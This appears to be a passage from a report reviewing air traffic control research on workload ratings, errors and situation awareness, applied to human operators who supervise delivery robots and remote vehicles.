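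Maior and colleagues had people do a spatial task, sometimes while giving ISA ratings and sometimes while seeing feedback on their workload from a sensor. The sensor shines near-infrared light through the skull to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Giving ratings affected both how well people did and how well they thought they had done, while the sensor feedback did not harm performance. The evidence from laboratory tasks therefore leans toward some intrusion, though studies of simulated air traffic control suggest that it is small.

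Robot supervisors' jobs differ in the same way as these experiments. Remote driving resembles the joystick task, and a center should never prompt someone who is steering a vehicle. An adviser who answers separate requests has natural breaks, and software could hold the prompt until she finishes her current request. But an overloaded adviser goes straight from one request to the next, so the software needs a time limit, perhaps two minutes, after which it records that she had no break.

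Based on Report 275, spoken ratings seem like a good option, particularly for advisers who already work with a mouse and keyboard. But colleagues would overhear the ratings, and an operator may not want them to hear a 5.

### Late and missing answers

Busy controllers put off the rating until they have dealt with more urgent work, and under heavy pressure they ignore it completely. This makes the rating a secondary task, one that people neglect when the main task takes all their attention. Most of Stein's controllers told him that if they missed a rating, it was because they were completely occupied. He therefore scored every missing answer as a 10, the maximum, and Willems and Truitt's software did the same.

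Late answers are harder to interpret. In Stein's study, the average response delay fell from 49.8 seconds in the first training hour to 34.1, 27.3 and 26.1 in the next three. The scenarios were meant to be equally difficult, so the delays fell because the controllers were getting used to the simulator. They also made fewer keyboard errors, and their average workload rating fell from 8.6 to 5.5. A new operator's slow answers may also reflect the strain of learning the job, or just unfamiliarity with the buttons. The center should wait until each operator has had several hours of practice, then compare her delays with her own usual ones.

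In Stein's figures, the average delay was longer than 20 seconds even in the fourth hour, so some, and probably many, of the answers would have counted as missing under a 20-second limit.

Willems and Truitt found that controllers took significantly longer to answer when they were controlling traffic than when they were only monitoring it. Doubling the aircraft arrival rate raised the ratings but had no significant effect on the delay. The 20-second limit may have hidden some of the effect by cutting off the longest delays. The result suggests that response delay distinguishes controlling traffic from monitoring it better than it distinguishes busy controllers from very busy ones.

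In the same experiment, the researchers also called the controller's landline with questions about the aircraft and timed how long the controller took to pick up. This delay did increase with traffic during active control. Answering the landline is already part of a controller's job, so a measure like this adds less work than a separate rating does. A robot center could similarly time how long an operator takes to answer a colleague's call.

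A late rating may also describe the wrong moment, because a controller who waits until she has time to answer may rate the calm after the peak. But the ISA reference page warns that people who have just come out of a heavy period may give too high a rating because that period is still on their minds. The rating alone doesn't show which of these has happened.

An operator may also miss a rating for reasons other than overload. The light or the network may have failed, or she may have left her desk or decided that the ratings are a nuisance. With equipment like Stein's, she may have tapped the button too quickly for it to register, which is most likely when she is in a hurry. If her job is mainly to watch, she may have stopped paying attention, and scoring the missed rating as a 10 would then give a drowsy operator the highest workload score.

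### An hour with two missing answers

Suppose an operator uses ISA every five minutes while answering robots' requests, each of which takes her about 40 seconds. These figures are invented:

| Time | Rating | Response delay (seconds) | Requests finished in the previous five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2:05 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2:10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2:15 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2:20 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
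| 2:25 | 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 2:30 | No answer | – | 7 |
| 2:35 | No answer | – | 7 |
| 2:40 | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| 2:45 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 2:50 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2:55 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The ten ratings she gave average 2.7. A colleague who pressed 3 at every prompt would average 3.0 and appear to have had the harder hour. The ISA reference page recommends the highest rating over the average, because most exercises have quiet periods at the start and end. Using the highest rating doesn't solve the problem here, since her highest recorded rating is a 4 and she gave no rating during the worst ten minutes.

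Judging by the other columns, she was almost certainly too busy to answer the missed prompts. In the five minutes before each one, she had finished seven requests, which is 4 minutes and 40 seconds of work. Her answers just before and after the gap were also much slower than usual. If she had instead finished no requests while robots were waiting, the manager should have suspected a fault, inattention or that she had left her desk, and gone to check.

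Scoring the two missing answers as 5 raises her average only to 3.1, but it raises the number of ratings at 4 or above from two to four, or from roughly 10 minutes of high workload to 20. The 5s are guesses, so the center should keep the gaps in its records and mark them clearly on the manager's chart. It can then calculate the results with and without the guesses. Whether a missing answer should set off an alarm is a separate decision.

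### Asking on a live shift

A rating prompt can distract a controller, which could be dangerous on a live shift but not in a simulator. An automatic prompt every two minutes would go against the advice in *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* that a person should trigger each prompt on a live shift.

The same page reports that ISA had not been used in field trials of air traffic control, mainly because such trials are rare. The closest example it gives from real operations is the Airbus test flights. The pilots had a four-key pad on the instrument panel, and an observer on board decided when to ask for a rating. The observer also rated the pilots' effort and classified their errors as minor, important or safety-related, so Airbus did not depend on the pilots' answers alone.

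Assigning an observer to two pilots is practical, but a robot center could not easily do the same for its operators. With 20 operators and a prompt every five minutes, someone would have to trigger 240 prompts an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The shift manager could prompt operators only when she has a reason to, such as a growing queue, but she would then miss overloads that don't show up in the queue. Software could instead hold back prompts at bad moments, though this departs from the advice. The risk is lowest where the vehicles stop safely and wait, as German law requires.

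Before paying for such software, the center can try the method by hand. An observer sits with one or two operators, turns on a light at suitable moments, and notes each answer and how long it took. This is too expensive for regular use, but it is accurate enough to reveal a serious drop in performance. The trial should include similar shifts without prompts. Stein noticed no harm from his ratings, but his controllers gave them in every run, so he had no runs without ratings for comparison.

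## Checking whether ratings predict errors

The idea that workload ratings predict errors combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that ratings follow taskload, so people press higher buttons when more aircraft or requests arrive. The second is that high ratings coincide with poor performance. The third is stronger, and an alarm depends on it: ratings rise before an error, early enough for someone to step in. If an operator approves a bad proposal at 10:05 and presses 5 at 10:06 because she has just noticed her mistake, her rating may be accurate, but it comes too late to prevent the error.

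### Ratings follow taskload

There is strong evidence that controllers' ratings rise with traffic. Stein's ten controllers each worked six one-hour runs, two at each of three traffic levels. The sector held an average of about five aircraft in the easy runs, nine in the medium runs and ten or eleven in the hard runs, which also had blocks of restricted airspace. The average ratings were about 3, 6 and 8 on the ten-point scale, and the correlation between rating and traffic level was .79.

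Stein then looked for a formula to predict the ratings from activity in the sector. He applied stepwise regression, which adds one measure at a time and keeps only those that improve the fit, to 13 measures. The final formula used three of them, which were how tightly the aircraft clustered, how many the controller passed on to other sectors, and how many heading changes the aircraft made. Together these had a correlation of .85 with the ratings and accounted for about 73% of the variation. (Stein's executive summary gives 85%, apparently by mistaking the correlation for its square.) When he selected from all the measures the simulator recorded, the correlation rose to .90. He fitted and checked the formulas on the same runs, so they would probably do a little worse on new traffic.

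More recently, *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control* (Edwards, Martin and colleagues, 2017) reported correlations of .71 to .85 between ratings and the number of aircraft, similar to the averages in Fincannon and Ahlstrom's comparison of scale lengths.

An operations center can count requests without asking anyone, so these high correlations are less useful to it than they look. Ratings are worth collecting only for what the count misses, which in Stein's data is at most the remaining 27% of the variation. Some of that must reflect real differences between controllers, such as skill or tiredness, and some is noise, but his correlations can't separate the two.

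### Ratings and performance at the same moment

Stein's two observers rated how hard and how effectively each controller was working. The harder they thought a controller was working, the less effective they thought he was, with a correlation of −.55. Both ratings came from the observers, so this is not a result about controllers' ratings of themselves. The observers knew which traffic level was running and could see which buttons the controller pressed, so they may have expected worse work in the hard runs and scored it lower. On the other hand, Stein suspected that they were reluctant to criticize fellow controllers. Their combined effectiveness score, out of 20, fell only from 19.2 in light traffic to 17.2 in heavy traffic.

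Controllers rated how stressful each run had been, and the runs they rated as more stressful also tended to get lower effectiveness scores from the observers (a correlation of −.65). But heavy traffic could have caused both the stress and the poorer work, because Stein's correlations pool all three traffic levels. A better test would compare runs with the same traffic to see whether the controllers who gave higher ratings did worse.

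Performance is also harder to measure than traffic. In *Investigating the Validity of Performance and Objective Workload Evaluation Research (POWER)* (Manning, Mills and colleagues, 2001), 16 FAA instructors watched recordings of real traffic from four sectors, estimated the workload of the controllers on duty and judged how well they had done. The researchers compared these judgments with measures that software calculated from the same recordings, such as the number of aircraft and of altitude changes. Some of these measures were related to workload, but their relationship with performance was less clear. One difficulty is that controllers can handle the same traffic well in different ways.

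Edwards and colleagues avoided relying on judges. Eight retired controllers handled simulated arrivals for Phoenix, and had to get each one past a fixed point within 30 seconds of its scheduled time while keeping all traffic separated. Traffic in a 90-minute run went either from high to low and back to high, or from low to high and back to low. In some runs the controller had to find and resolve conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to come too close), and in others software did this for him. Every three minutes he rated his workload on a six-point scale similar to ISA. The table gives the correlation between the average rating and the average delay of the arriving aircraft:

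| Traffic pattern | Controller resolves conflicts | Software resolves conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| High, low, high | .39 | .58 |
| Low, high, low | −.09 | −.10 |

Higher ratings went with longer delays in runs that started busy, but not in runs that started quiet. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the quiet middle of a high-low-high run let controllers recover and prepare, while a quiet start may have left them less alert for what followed. They call their results provisional. Each correlation in the table also uses about 30 pairs of averages across all eight controllers, so it doesn't show whether an individual's rating is related to his own performance.

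Delay may be a misleading measure here too. Average delays went above 30 seconds about an hour into both kinds of run, around when the researchers had planned conflicts. The controllers were probably letting arrivals run late to keep aircraft apart. That would be a sensible choice, so a longer delay does not necessarily show a loss of control.

The earlier traffic affected the ratings. When controllers resolved conflicts themselves in the low-high-low runs, their average rating was 2.78 in the first quiet period and 3.33 in the second, although the number of aircraft was about the same. A manager who sees an operator press 3 instead of 2 after a busy spell can't tell from the rating alone whether the operator is tired or still thinking about the peak.

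As traffic built up, the average rating started to rise slightly before the number of aircraft did, perhaps because controllers could see the traffic coming. This is mildly encouraging for early warning, but only of more work, not of an error. A robot adviser may not get even that warning, since requests can arrive from anywhere in the fleet without notice.

### When ratings and errors part ways

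Better evidence would come from a simulation in which people made real separation errors. *National Simulation Capability (NSC) Reduced Vertical Separation Minima (RVSM) Phase III Result Report* (Seeger, Canaras and Kopardekar, 1997) describes one from the en route center in Miami. Aviation authorities wanted to cut the required vertical separation between aircraft above 29,000 feet on Atlantic routes from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Controllers worked hour-long scenarios under the old and new rules. Staff asked them to rate their workload from 1 to 8 every 15 minutes, and other controllers watched for errors.

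According to the abstract, the new rules increased workload without a corresponding increase in errors. This was true in one of the lighter scenarios, which had 27 aircraft in each of two sectors. Average ratings rose slightly but stayed below 3, and the observers recorded one error under the old rules and none under the new.

In the busiest scenario, with 39 aircraft, ratings were higher under the new rules than under the old ones, and errors rose from five to seven, with five runs under each set of rules. Three of the seven errors were violations of the new rules, which controllers could not have committed under the old ones. Without these, errors fell from five to four. The numbers are too small to support a conclusion either way.

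Errors sometimes increased without a clear increase in the controllers' ratings, which is more worrying for anyone planning an alarm. The researchers repeated the busiest scenario under the new rules with a radar failure or bad weather added, and controllers made at least 13 errors in four runs. The observers thought workload had gone up significantly, but the controllers' own ratings did not increase significantly, either during the runs or afterward. In a different sector, errors went from none to three when the new rules came in. Controllers there gave higher ratings after the runs, but the ratings collected during the runs, which are the kind an alarm would use, did not change significantly across that scenario.

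With only four or five runs of each kind, the study could easily have missed a real increase in the ratings. Seeger and colleagues also compared averages for whole conditions and did not check whether the teams that made errors had given higher ratings shortly beforehand.

### How controllers protect performance

Workload ratings can rise without a rise in errors because controllers adapt as traffic grows, using the methods the National Research Council lists. The psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio described such changes of strategy in 1971. A study that counts only errors may therefore find no link with ratings until controllers have few ways left to adapt.

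The simulations contain several examples of controllers changing how they worked. Stein told his controllers that they could refuse aircraft from neighboring sectors when they had all they could handle. The time that incoming aircraft waited for acceptance was the first measure to enter his regression when all measures were available. Controllers in Miami seem to have spent less time tidying the aircraft labels on their screens under the new rules, and in emergencies those at the radar position assigned fewer altitudes. The three-person teams also divided communication differently in emergencies. The radar controller sent 22% more messages and the hand-off controller sent 27% fewer, while the associate's share of headset communication more than doubled.

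Controllers also plan ahead. According to Edwards and colleagues, they use quiet periods, when they judge it safe, to recover and prepare for the next busy one. The researchers also suggest that software that takes over part of the job may leave people with fewer ways to adapt. That would explain why ratings and delays were more closely linked when software resolved the conflicts, at least in the runs that started busy.

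An adviser who answers robots' requests one at a time may be unable to make the robots wait or pass requests to a colleague. If so, her performance may suffer at a lower workload than a controller's would.

These adjustments can also make the ratings misleading. An operator who stops checking the second camera has made her job easier, so she may press 3 where she would otherwise have pressed 4. Her rating would then fall as the risk of a bad approval rose. A center should therefore record what operators tend to cut first, such as the second camera check or the time they spend looking at a scene before answering. These change more often than serious errors occur, and the software can log them without asking anyone.

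### Error records by workload level

Studies from the 1960s onward found that more errors happened in light and moderate traffic than in heavy traffic, which seems at first to suggest that high workload is safer. David Schroeder and Lendell Nye analyzed about 2,000 American errors and deviations from 1985 to 1988 in *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control*, a collection edited by Rodgers (1993). In a deviation, aircraft stay far enough apart, but one enters another controller's airspace without approval. After each event, a quality specialist had rated traffic complexity on a five-point scale. Complexity was below average in 25% of cases, average in 39% and above average in 36%. The controller had six aircraft or fewer in 31% of cases, seven to eleven in 45%, and twelve or more in 24%.

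These percentages show how the errors were distributed across levels, not how likely an error was at each level. Similarly, most car crash deaths in a region might happen in good weather simply because the weather there is usually good. To find the risk, we have to divide the number of errors at each level by the time controllers spent at that level, and as Schroeder and Nye point out, nobody had recorded that time.

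Suppose two centers each have 100 errors, divided among the levels in the same way as Schroeder and Nye's. The hours in this table are invented:

| Workload | Errors at each center | Hours at Center A | Errors per 10,000 hours at A | Hours at Center B | Errors per 10,000 hours at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 50,000 | 5.0 | 20,000 | 12.5 |
| Moderate | 39 | 40,000 | 9.8 | 30,000 | 13.0 |
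| High | 36 | 10,000 | 36.0 | 50,000 | 7.2 |

At Center A, an hour of high workload is about seven times as risky as an hour of low workload. At Center B, it is a little over half as risky. The two centers have identical error counts, so a manager who has only the counts can't tell whether high-workload hours are riskier. A robot operations center can avoid this problem by keeping the ratings from all shifts, not only those on which something went wrong.

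The complexity scores also have faults. Events that the specialists called "easy" involved 1 to 13 aircraft, and those they called "complex" involved 5 to 40. At Miami, 21% of events counted as above average in complexity, compared with 53% at Denver. Schroeder and Nye could not tell whether the traffic or the scoring differed.

The records are more informative about the kinds of error. Faulty computer entries or flight strips contributed to 16% of events when traffic was light by the standards of that center's events, and to 37% when it was heaviest. For poor briefings at a change of controller, the share rose from 2% to 10%, though this is based on only 16 cases at the two extremes. Communication problems stayed at around 30% throughout. A workload alarm might therefore give some warning of bookkeeping mistakes but very little of misheard instructions. Workload also seems not to predict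 how severe an error will be. In the same collection, Rodgers and Nye found that neither the number of aircraft nor the complexity of the traffic was significantly related to the severity of errors between 1988 and 1991.

### Ratings around real errors

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic*, came closest to testing an alarm by asking controllers to rate replays of real errors. They wanted something better than complexity scores from investigators, who had little or no training in what to count. They replayed the ten minutes before each of 14 errors that happened at the Atlanta en route center in 1993 and 1994, using the original radar picture and voice recordings. Twenty Atlanta controllers watched, each seeing only errors from the part of the center where they were qualified to work.

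The replay stopped twice, once two minutes before the error and once at the moment it happened. The viewers knew there would be stops but not when, and nobody told them when an error would occur. At each stop the screen went blank, and the viewers marked on a map the aircraft they remembered, answered questions about them, and filled in the NASA-TLX.

Workload ratings were significantly higher when the error occurred than two minutes earlier (F(1,109) = 24.08). F compares the difference between two sets of ratings with the scatter within them. If there were no real difference, a value this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The number of aircraft had not increased, so traffic alone doesn't explain the rise.

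This result doesn't support an alarm, partly because the viewers were not controlling the traffic. They rated the workload they thought they would have had in the controller's place. The controller on duty may have felt quite different, particularly if he had missed the problem. In eight of the twelve cases where his awareness was recorded, he did not know that an error was happening, and someone who hasn't noticed two aircraft converging has no reason to report a higher workload because of them.

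The error itself may also have raised the ratings, as Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge. Their subscale results fit this explanation. The increase was by far the clearest for performance (F = 41.7) and frustration (F = 30.1), which one would expect to change when a viewer sees things go wrong. Mental demand and effort rose much less clearly (F = 5.7 and 5.2), and physical demand did not change significantly. On average, more than four in five viewers identified the pair of aircraft involved once the error had happened. In ten of the fourteen replays, no viewer had named that pair as a coming problem two minutes earlier.

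In any case, the timing is wrong for an alarm, because a manager would need the rating from two minutes before the error, or preferably earlier, to be higher than usual. Endsley and Rodgers used that rating as their baseline and had no replays of ordinary traffic without errors, so we can't tell whether it was already high. People might also give higher ratings at the second stop simply because it comes later in the ten-minute replay.

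Workload ratings were only weakly linked to situation awareness. Viewers who rated their workload higher remembered fewer of the aircraft, were less accurate about headings, and were less likely to know whether aircraft had finished carrying out their instructions. These links were statistically significant, but none accounted for more than 6.5% of the variation. The number of aircraft was a better predictor, accounting for 33% of the variation in how many viewers remembered. Neither the ratings nor the number of aircraft was significantly related to whether viewers spotted aircraft that were too close together or about to be.

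That last result matches how controllers set priorities. The viewers recognized 86% of the separation problems, although they remembered only 67% of the aircraft and knew the speed of just 28% of those. They seem to have kept track of what mattered most and paid less attention to details. Endsley and Rodgers think this usually works, but that it occasionally makes controllers miss an error, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly.

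The causes of the 14 errors also suggest that a workload alarm would help little. At least five involved a controller whose attention was on other aircraft, and several came from misjudging how fast an aircraft would climb or descend. The reviewers specifically blamed high workload for only one. One error happened at low workload, with two aircraft in the sector, so no threshold for high ratings would have caught it.

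### Testing for early warning

None of these researchers compared ratings from before an error with the same people's ratings at similar times when no error followed. Anyone who proposes a workload alarm should have to present a study that makes this comparison, preferably a recent one with people who supervise robots. Without one, a center would have to run the comparison itself.

The main obstacle is that serious errors are rare. American en route centers recorded 430 in 1993 while handling about 37 million aircraft, or one for every 86,000. Manning and colleagues consider errors too infrequent to be much use for judging individual controllers. A robot center could pool errors across its operators and also count smaller mistakes, such as advice that a second operator would reverse on review.

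Imagine that a center collects ISA ratings every five minutes and finds 30 clear mistakes in a year. For each one, an analyst takes the last rating the operator gave at least five minutes before the mistake. The analyst then finds four ratings by the same operator from other days, at a similar point in the shift and with a similar number of requests, when no mistake followed. Suppose the results are as follows:

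| | Ratings | Rated 4 or 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a mistake | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| At matched times without one | 120 | 24 | 20% |

High ratings would then be twice as common before mistakes as at other times. Because the analyst matched the number of requests, a count of requests could not provide this information. But 18 of the 30 mistakes would still have come without a high rating. The 40% is also uncertain, because with only 30 mistakes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Whether the ratings are good enough for an alarm also depends on how often a high rating is not followed by a mistake.

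The analyst has to decide when a mistake begins. In air traffic control, the official error occurs when two aircraft get too close, but the controller may have given the wrong instruction several minutes earlier. A rating given between those two moments comes before the official error but after the controller's mistake. For robot supervision, the analyst should date the mistake to when the supervisor approves the bad proposal, not when the robot hits something.

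Missing ratings need a category of their own in this comparison, since they don't always mean overload.

Managers should not see or act on the ratings during the test. If they send help whenever someone presses 5, they may prevent the mistakes that would have followed, which would make the ratings look worthless. Operators must still be able to ask for relief in the usual way. The center should record each request, since relief that arrives after a high rating can also prevent a mistake and make an accurate rating look like a false alarm.

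## Interpreting low ratings from people who mainly monitor

A low workload rating from a controller who is directing traffic is usually good news. Her traffic keeps moving only if she does her job, so if she has time to spare and no aircraft are late or too close together, she is probably coping. A robot that drives itself carries on whether or not its supervisor is paying attention, so a low rating from her mostly reflects how little she has to do. Suppose an operator is watching twelve delivery robots, one of which has been heading toward a closed bridge for four minutes. She might press 2 on ISA because she has noticed and is waiting to see whether the robot turns around, or because she hasn't noticed.

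### Controllers who only watched

In the 1990s the FAA was planning to let airlines choose more of their own routes, which could have turned controllers into monitors. Willems and Truitt tested how this change would affect them. Each controller worked four half-hour runs. In two they controlled traffic as usual, and in the other two the aircraft kept apart without their help, software passed the aircraft between sectors, and the controllers' only instruction was to monitor. Traffic was moderate in some runs, with a new aircraft about every two minutes, and heavy in others, with one about every minute.

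The researchers tested situation awareness in two ways. In the six phone calls per run described earlier, they asked about either the present (which of two aircraft was higher) or the near future (which would reach an intersection first). The radar display stayed on, so the controller could look for the answer, and a quick answer suggested he knew where to look. After each run, the controllers saw the aircraft's final positions without labels and tried to put each label back.

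| | Watching, moderate traffic | Watching, busy traffic | Controlling, moderate traffic | Controlling, busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (ATWIT, 1–10) | 2.38 | 3.04 | 3.91 | 6.35 |
| Seconds to answer about the present | 2.71 | 6.21 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Seconds to answer about the future | 4.17 | 3.80 | 3.83 | 4.23 |
| Labels put back correctly | 52% | 37% | 64% | 43% |
| Controller's rating of his own awareness | 6.75 | 7.38 | 7.31 | 6.19 |

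Controllers rated watching busy traffic as less work than controlling moderate traffic. But when watching busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as in any other condition. They also remembered fewer aircraft after watching than after controlling.

The controllers did not notice their loss of awareness. Their average rating of their own awareness was highest when they watched busy traffic, which was also when their answers were slowest. The differences between these self-ratings were not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that watching made controllers overconfident. Still, a manager who asked them how well they were following the traffic would not have learned of the loss.

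Some other simple checks would have failed too. Controllers' eyes fixated about 2,770 times per run when they watched and 2,830 times when they controlled traffic, so counting these fixations alone would have shown almost no difference. Controllers also answered the workload prompts faster when they watched, so a quick answer doesn't show that someone is following the traffic.

Willems and Truitt offer two explanations. People tend to remember what they have done themselves better than what someone else has done for them. Controllers who were only watching also had little reason to plan ahead, since no pilot would carry out their plans.

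The evidence for slower answers is weaker than it looks in the table. Each condition had its own traffic and its own questions, so the 6.21 seconds comes from just three questions about the present, which may have been harder than the others. The analysis also treated each controller's three answers as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The recall test supports the general finding, but the effect of traffic was different. Watching lowered controllers' recall scores by 12 percentage points in moderate traffic and only 6 in busy traffic, while it slowed their answers only in busy traffic.

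It's also unclear how much this loss would matter. Watching had no significant effect on answers about the future, which may matter more than answers about the present. In other FAA research, controllers who understood the present situation better had more actions left to perform at the end, while those who better understood what was coming tended to get better results. Willems and Truitt's watchers had no conflicts to resolve, so nobody could tell whether they would have missed one.

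### Watching for conflicts

Edwards, Homola and colleagues, in *Multifactor interactions and the air traffic controller*, did give their participants conflicts to find. (This was a separate experiment from the one with arrivals at Phoenix.) Eight former controllers worked hour-long simulations with about 20% more traffic than the sector's usual maximum of 18 aircraft. Every three minutes they gave an ISA rating and then answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic. They always had to find pairs of aircraft on course to come too close, and press a key to report them. The researchers varied how much of the remaining work software did:

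| What the controller did | Average ISA rating | Answers to awareness questions | Time to report a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found conflicts only | 3.09 | Slower | 340 seconds (slowest) |
| Found conflicts and handed aircraft between sectors | 3.46 | Faster | 282 seconds (fastest) |
| Found conflicts and decided on requests | 3.39 | Slower | Third fastest |
| All of these | 3.71 | Faster | Second fastest |

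The controllers with the least to do gave the lowest workload ratings and reported conflicts the latest, about a minute later than those who also handed aircraft between sectors. But controllers who did all the tasks were not significantly faster than those who only looked for conflicts. The second and third conditions had almost the same workload ratings but significantly different reporting times, which is the most awkward result for anyone who relies on ratings.

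The kind of work may therefore matter more than the amount. Accepting an aircraft from the next sector makes a controller look at it and note where it is going. Edwards and colleagues think routine tasks like this helped the controllers keep their picture of the traffic up to date. If that is right, a robot company that automates every small task could remove the ones that keep its operators informed.

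The researchers also suggest that controllers who only looked for conflicts had too little to do and became less engaged. The ratings don't fit this very well, because an average of 3.09 is "fair" on ISA rather than "low", although there could have been some quiet spells at the start and end of each run that don't show in the average.

Another explanation is that the controllers saw the conflicts and chose to wait. Controllers who have time often wait because many apparent conflicts resolve themselves, and waiting avoids unnecessary instructions to pilots. When they are busy, they act sooner to avoid falling behind. A late report could therefore reflect good judgment. The slower answers to the awareness questions are some evidence against this explanation, since a person who is deliberately waiting should still know what the aircraft are doing. A better test would have recorded how much time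 was left to separate the aircraft when the controller reported the conflict.

Edwards and colleagues also asked whether low workload and poor awareness are especially harmful together. They split the ratings and the answer times at their midpoints and compared the groups. Among people who only looked for conflicts, those with low workload and slow answers took longest to report them. But none of the differences between groups was significant, and the pattern changed from one condition to the next. When controllers also decided on requests, the group with low workload and slow answers was the fastest. With eight participants, these patterns could easily be chance. Edwards and colleagues also report the slowest group's average as 324 seconds, below the 340-second average for the whole condition. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same conflicts.

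Automation can raise workload ratings. In *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, Willems and Heiney (2002) gave 16 controllers paper flight strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. More automation raised workload and trust in the tool, and generally lowered awareness. These controllers were still directing the traffic, so the software gave them another display to read. Those in the assisting position spent more of their time looking at the tool and less looking at the radar. A center that adds a prediction tool to an operator's screen may see higher ratings, and the extra work won't necessarily make her better informed.

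### Why some monitoring gets high ratings

Psychologists who study vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, have found that people can rate monitoring as very demanding. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, argues against the older view that such tasks take little effort and that people miss things because a lack of stimulation makes them sluggish. The paper draws on workload ratings, brain measurements and reports of stress.

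*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) describes one of the experiments behind this argument. Students acted as factory inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, a row of three dots representing an electronic part appeared on a screen for a fifth of a second. In one part out of 20, an outer dot was half a centimeter too far from the middle one, and the student had to reject that part. Each student sat alone in a soundproof booth without a watch or phone, got no feedback and did not know when the session would end.

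The students caught fewer defects as time went on. Their average NASA-TLX scores afterward were near the top of the scale, far above those of students who had sorted playing cards by suit. The card sorting lasted only four minutes, which may explain part of the gap. The students who looked for defects were also more distressed and worried than the card sorters, and less engaged.

Grier and colleagues tested a rival theory, that repetitive tasks make people stop trying. Half the students pressed a key for every defect and did nothing for a good part. The other half did the reverse, a version that the theory's supporters had designed to make responses automatic. If these students had stopped trying, they should have rated the task as less work than the first group did, but the two groups' average scores were almost identical.

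This shows that the students felt they had worked hard. They gave only one rating, at the end, so it doesn't show whether they kept their attention on the dots throughout. *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance Through the Lenses of the NASA-TLX* points out that the questionnaire also doesn't identify which mental resources a task uses.

So people who mainly watched gave low ratings in Willems and Truitt's simulator and high ones in Grier's booth. The tasks differed in several ways that could explain this:

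- **How long the information lasted.** A student who looked away for a second could miss a part completely, but an aircraft stays on the radar for many minutes.
- **Whether there was anything to find.** The students had to make 1,000 small judgments and catch 50 defects. The controllers had no set task beyond monitoring.
- **What people compared it with.** The controllers also worked runs in which they directed the traffic, so watching must have seemed easy. The students had no harder version to compare with theirs.
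- **Time and surroundings.** The students worked for longer, alone, with no idea when they could stop.

The choice of scale probably also affects the ratings. Willems and Truitt described the levels of ATWIT in terms of whether the controller could complete the tasks at hand, and someone with almost no tasks can hardly give a high rating. ISA puts boredom at its lowest level. NASA-TLX has separate ratings for effort and frustration, and a dull task can raise both.

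For example, an operator who has watched twelve quiet camera feeds for three hours might press 1 on ISA. On NASA-TLX she might rate mental demand at 60, physical demand at 5, temporal demand at 20, performance at 40, effort at 75 and frustration at 70. Her raw score would be 270 ÷ 6 = 45, not far below the 51.7 in the earlier example of an operator who had just finished a busy hour. Neither answer is wrong, because she had almost nothing to do but found it hard to keep watching.

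The timing of the ratings probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Willems and Truitt also asked controllers after each run how hard they had worked, and the average ratings for watching were still low, at 2.9 and 3.6 out of 10. None of these experiments gave both kinds of scale to the same watchers, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the task and how much from the questions. A center could easily find out by having operators who give ISA ratings also complete a NASA-TLX at the end of some quiet shifts.

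The length of the shift also matters. Controllers' ATWIT ratings stayed flat throughout the half hour they spent watching, but some of the radar and sonar studies that Willems and Truitt cite found that attention declined only after about two hours. Steady ratings of 2 early in a shift are therefore weak evidence about the third hour.

### Checking whether a quiet operator is following

High workload and poor vigilance are only two of the reasons people miss things. Endsley and Rodgers describe an analysis of 33 incidents involving a lapse in situation awareness, which air traffic staff had reported voluntarily. In 17 of them, someone had failed to look at available information. Nine of those failures were due to distraction by another task, three to high workload, and two to poor vigilance. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, but these suggest that a center needs to check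 more directly whether its operators know what is happening.

The simplest way to check a supervisor's awareness is to ask questions, as Willems and Truitt did by phone. A robot supervisor might be asked "Which of your robots is stopped?" or "Which will reach the closed street first?" Questions about the future, like the second, are probably more useful, given the FAA result.

Timing the pickup and the answer separately makes the call more informative. A busy operator is slow to pick up, while one who has lost track picks up quickly but takes a long time to answer, as controllers did when they watched busy traffic. Suppose Ana and Ben have both pressed 2 for the past two hours, and both pick up within three seconds. Ana answers correctly in another three seconds, while Ben takes nine and gets it wrong. Although their workload ratings are the same, Ben's manager should check on him. A single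 wrong answer could be chance, so the manager should ask again before drawing any conclusion.

Every question interrupts the operator, and someone has to write questions whose answers the center knows. Edwards and colleagues asked 20 an hour, which is too many for a live shift. Two an hour might be tolerable, but collecting even ten answers would take most of a shift. On yes-or-no questions, someone who knows nothing will be right half the time by guessing. Edwards and colleagues noticed that answers slowed as ISA ratings rose to 4 but sped up again at 5, perhaps because overloaded controllers just wanted to clear the question from their screens. The center therefore has to score accuracy as well as speed.

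Asking an operator about robot 7 also makes her look at robot 7, which changes what the question measures. Endsley and Rodgers avoided this by blanking the screen first, which is fine for a replay but not for a live fleet. The questions also suit only people who are supposed to follow several robots over time. An adviser who sees one unfamiliar scene and then leaves it has no fleet to track, so the center would have to ask her about that scene instead.

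How quickly operators normally answer will vary from job to job. The National Research Council warns that monitoring quality is likely to differ between types of air traffic control and even between sectors, so here too a center should compare operators with their own usual results. Researchers have considered acting on such measurements automatically. *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation* describes an attempt to use a controller's awareness to decide when to shift work between the person and the software.

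A center can also plant a problem, such as a recorded clip of a blocked robot, and see whether the operator reports it. This tests the job itself, including whether she notices a problem without being asked. The conflicts in Edwards and colleagues' simulations and the defects in Grier's experiment worked this way.

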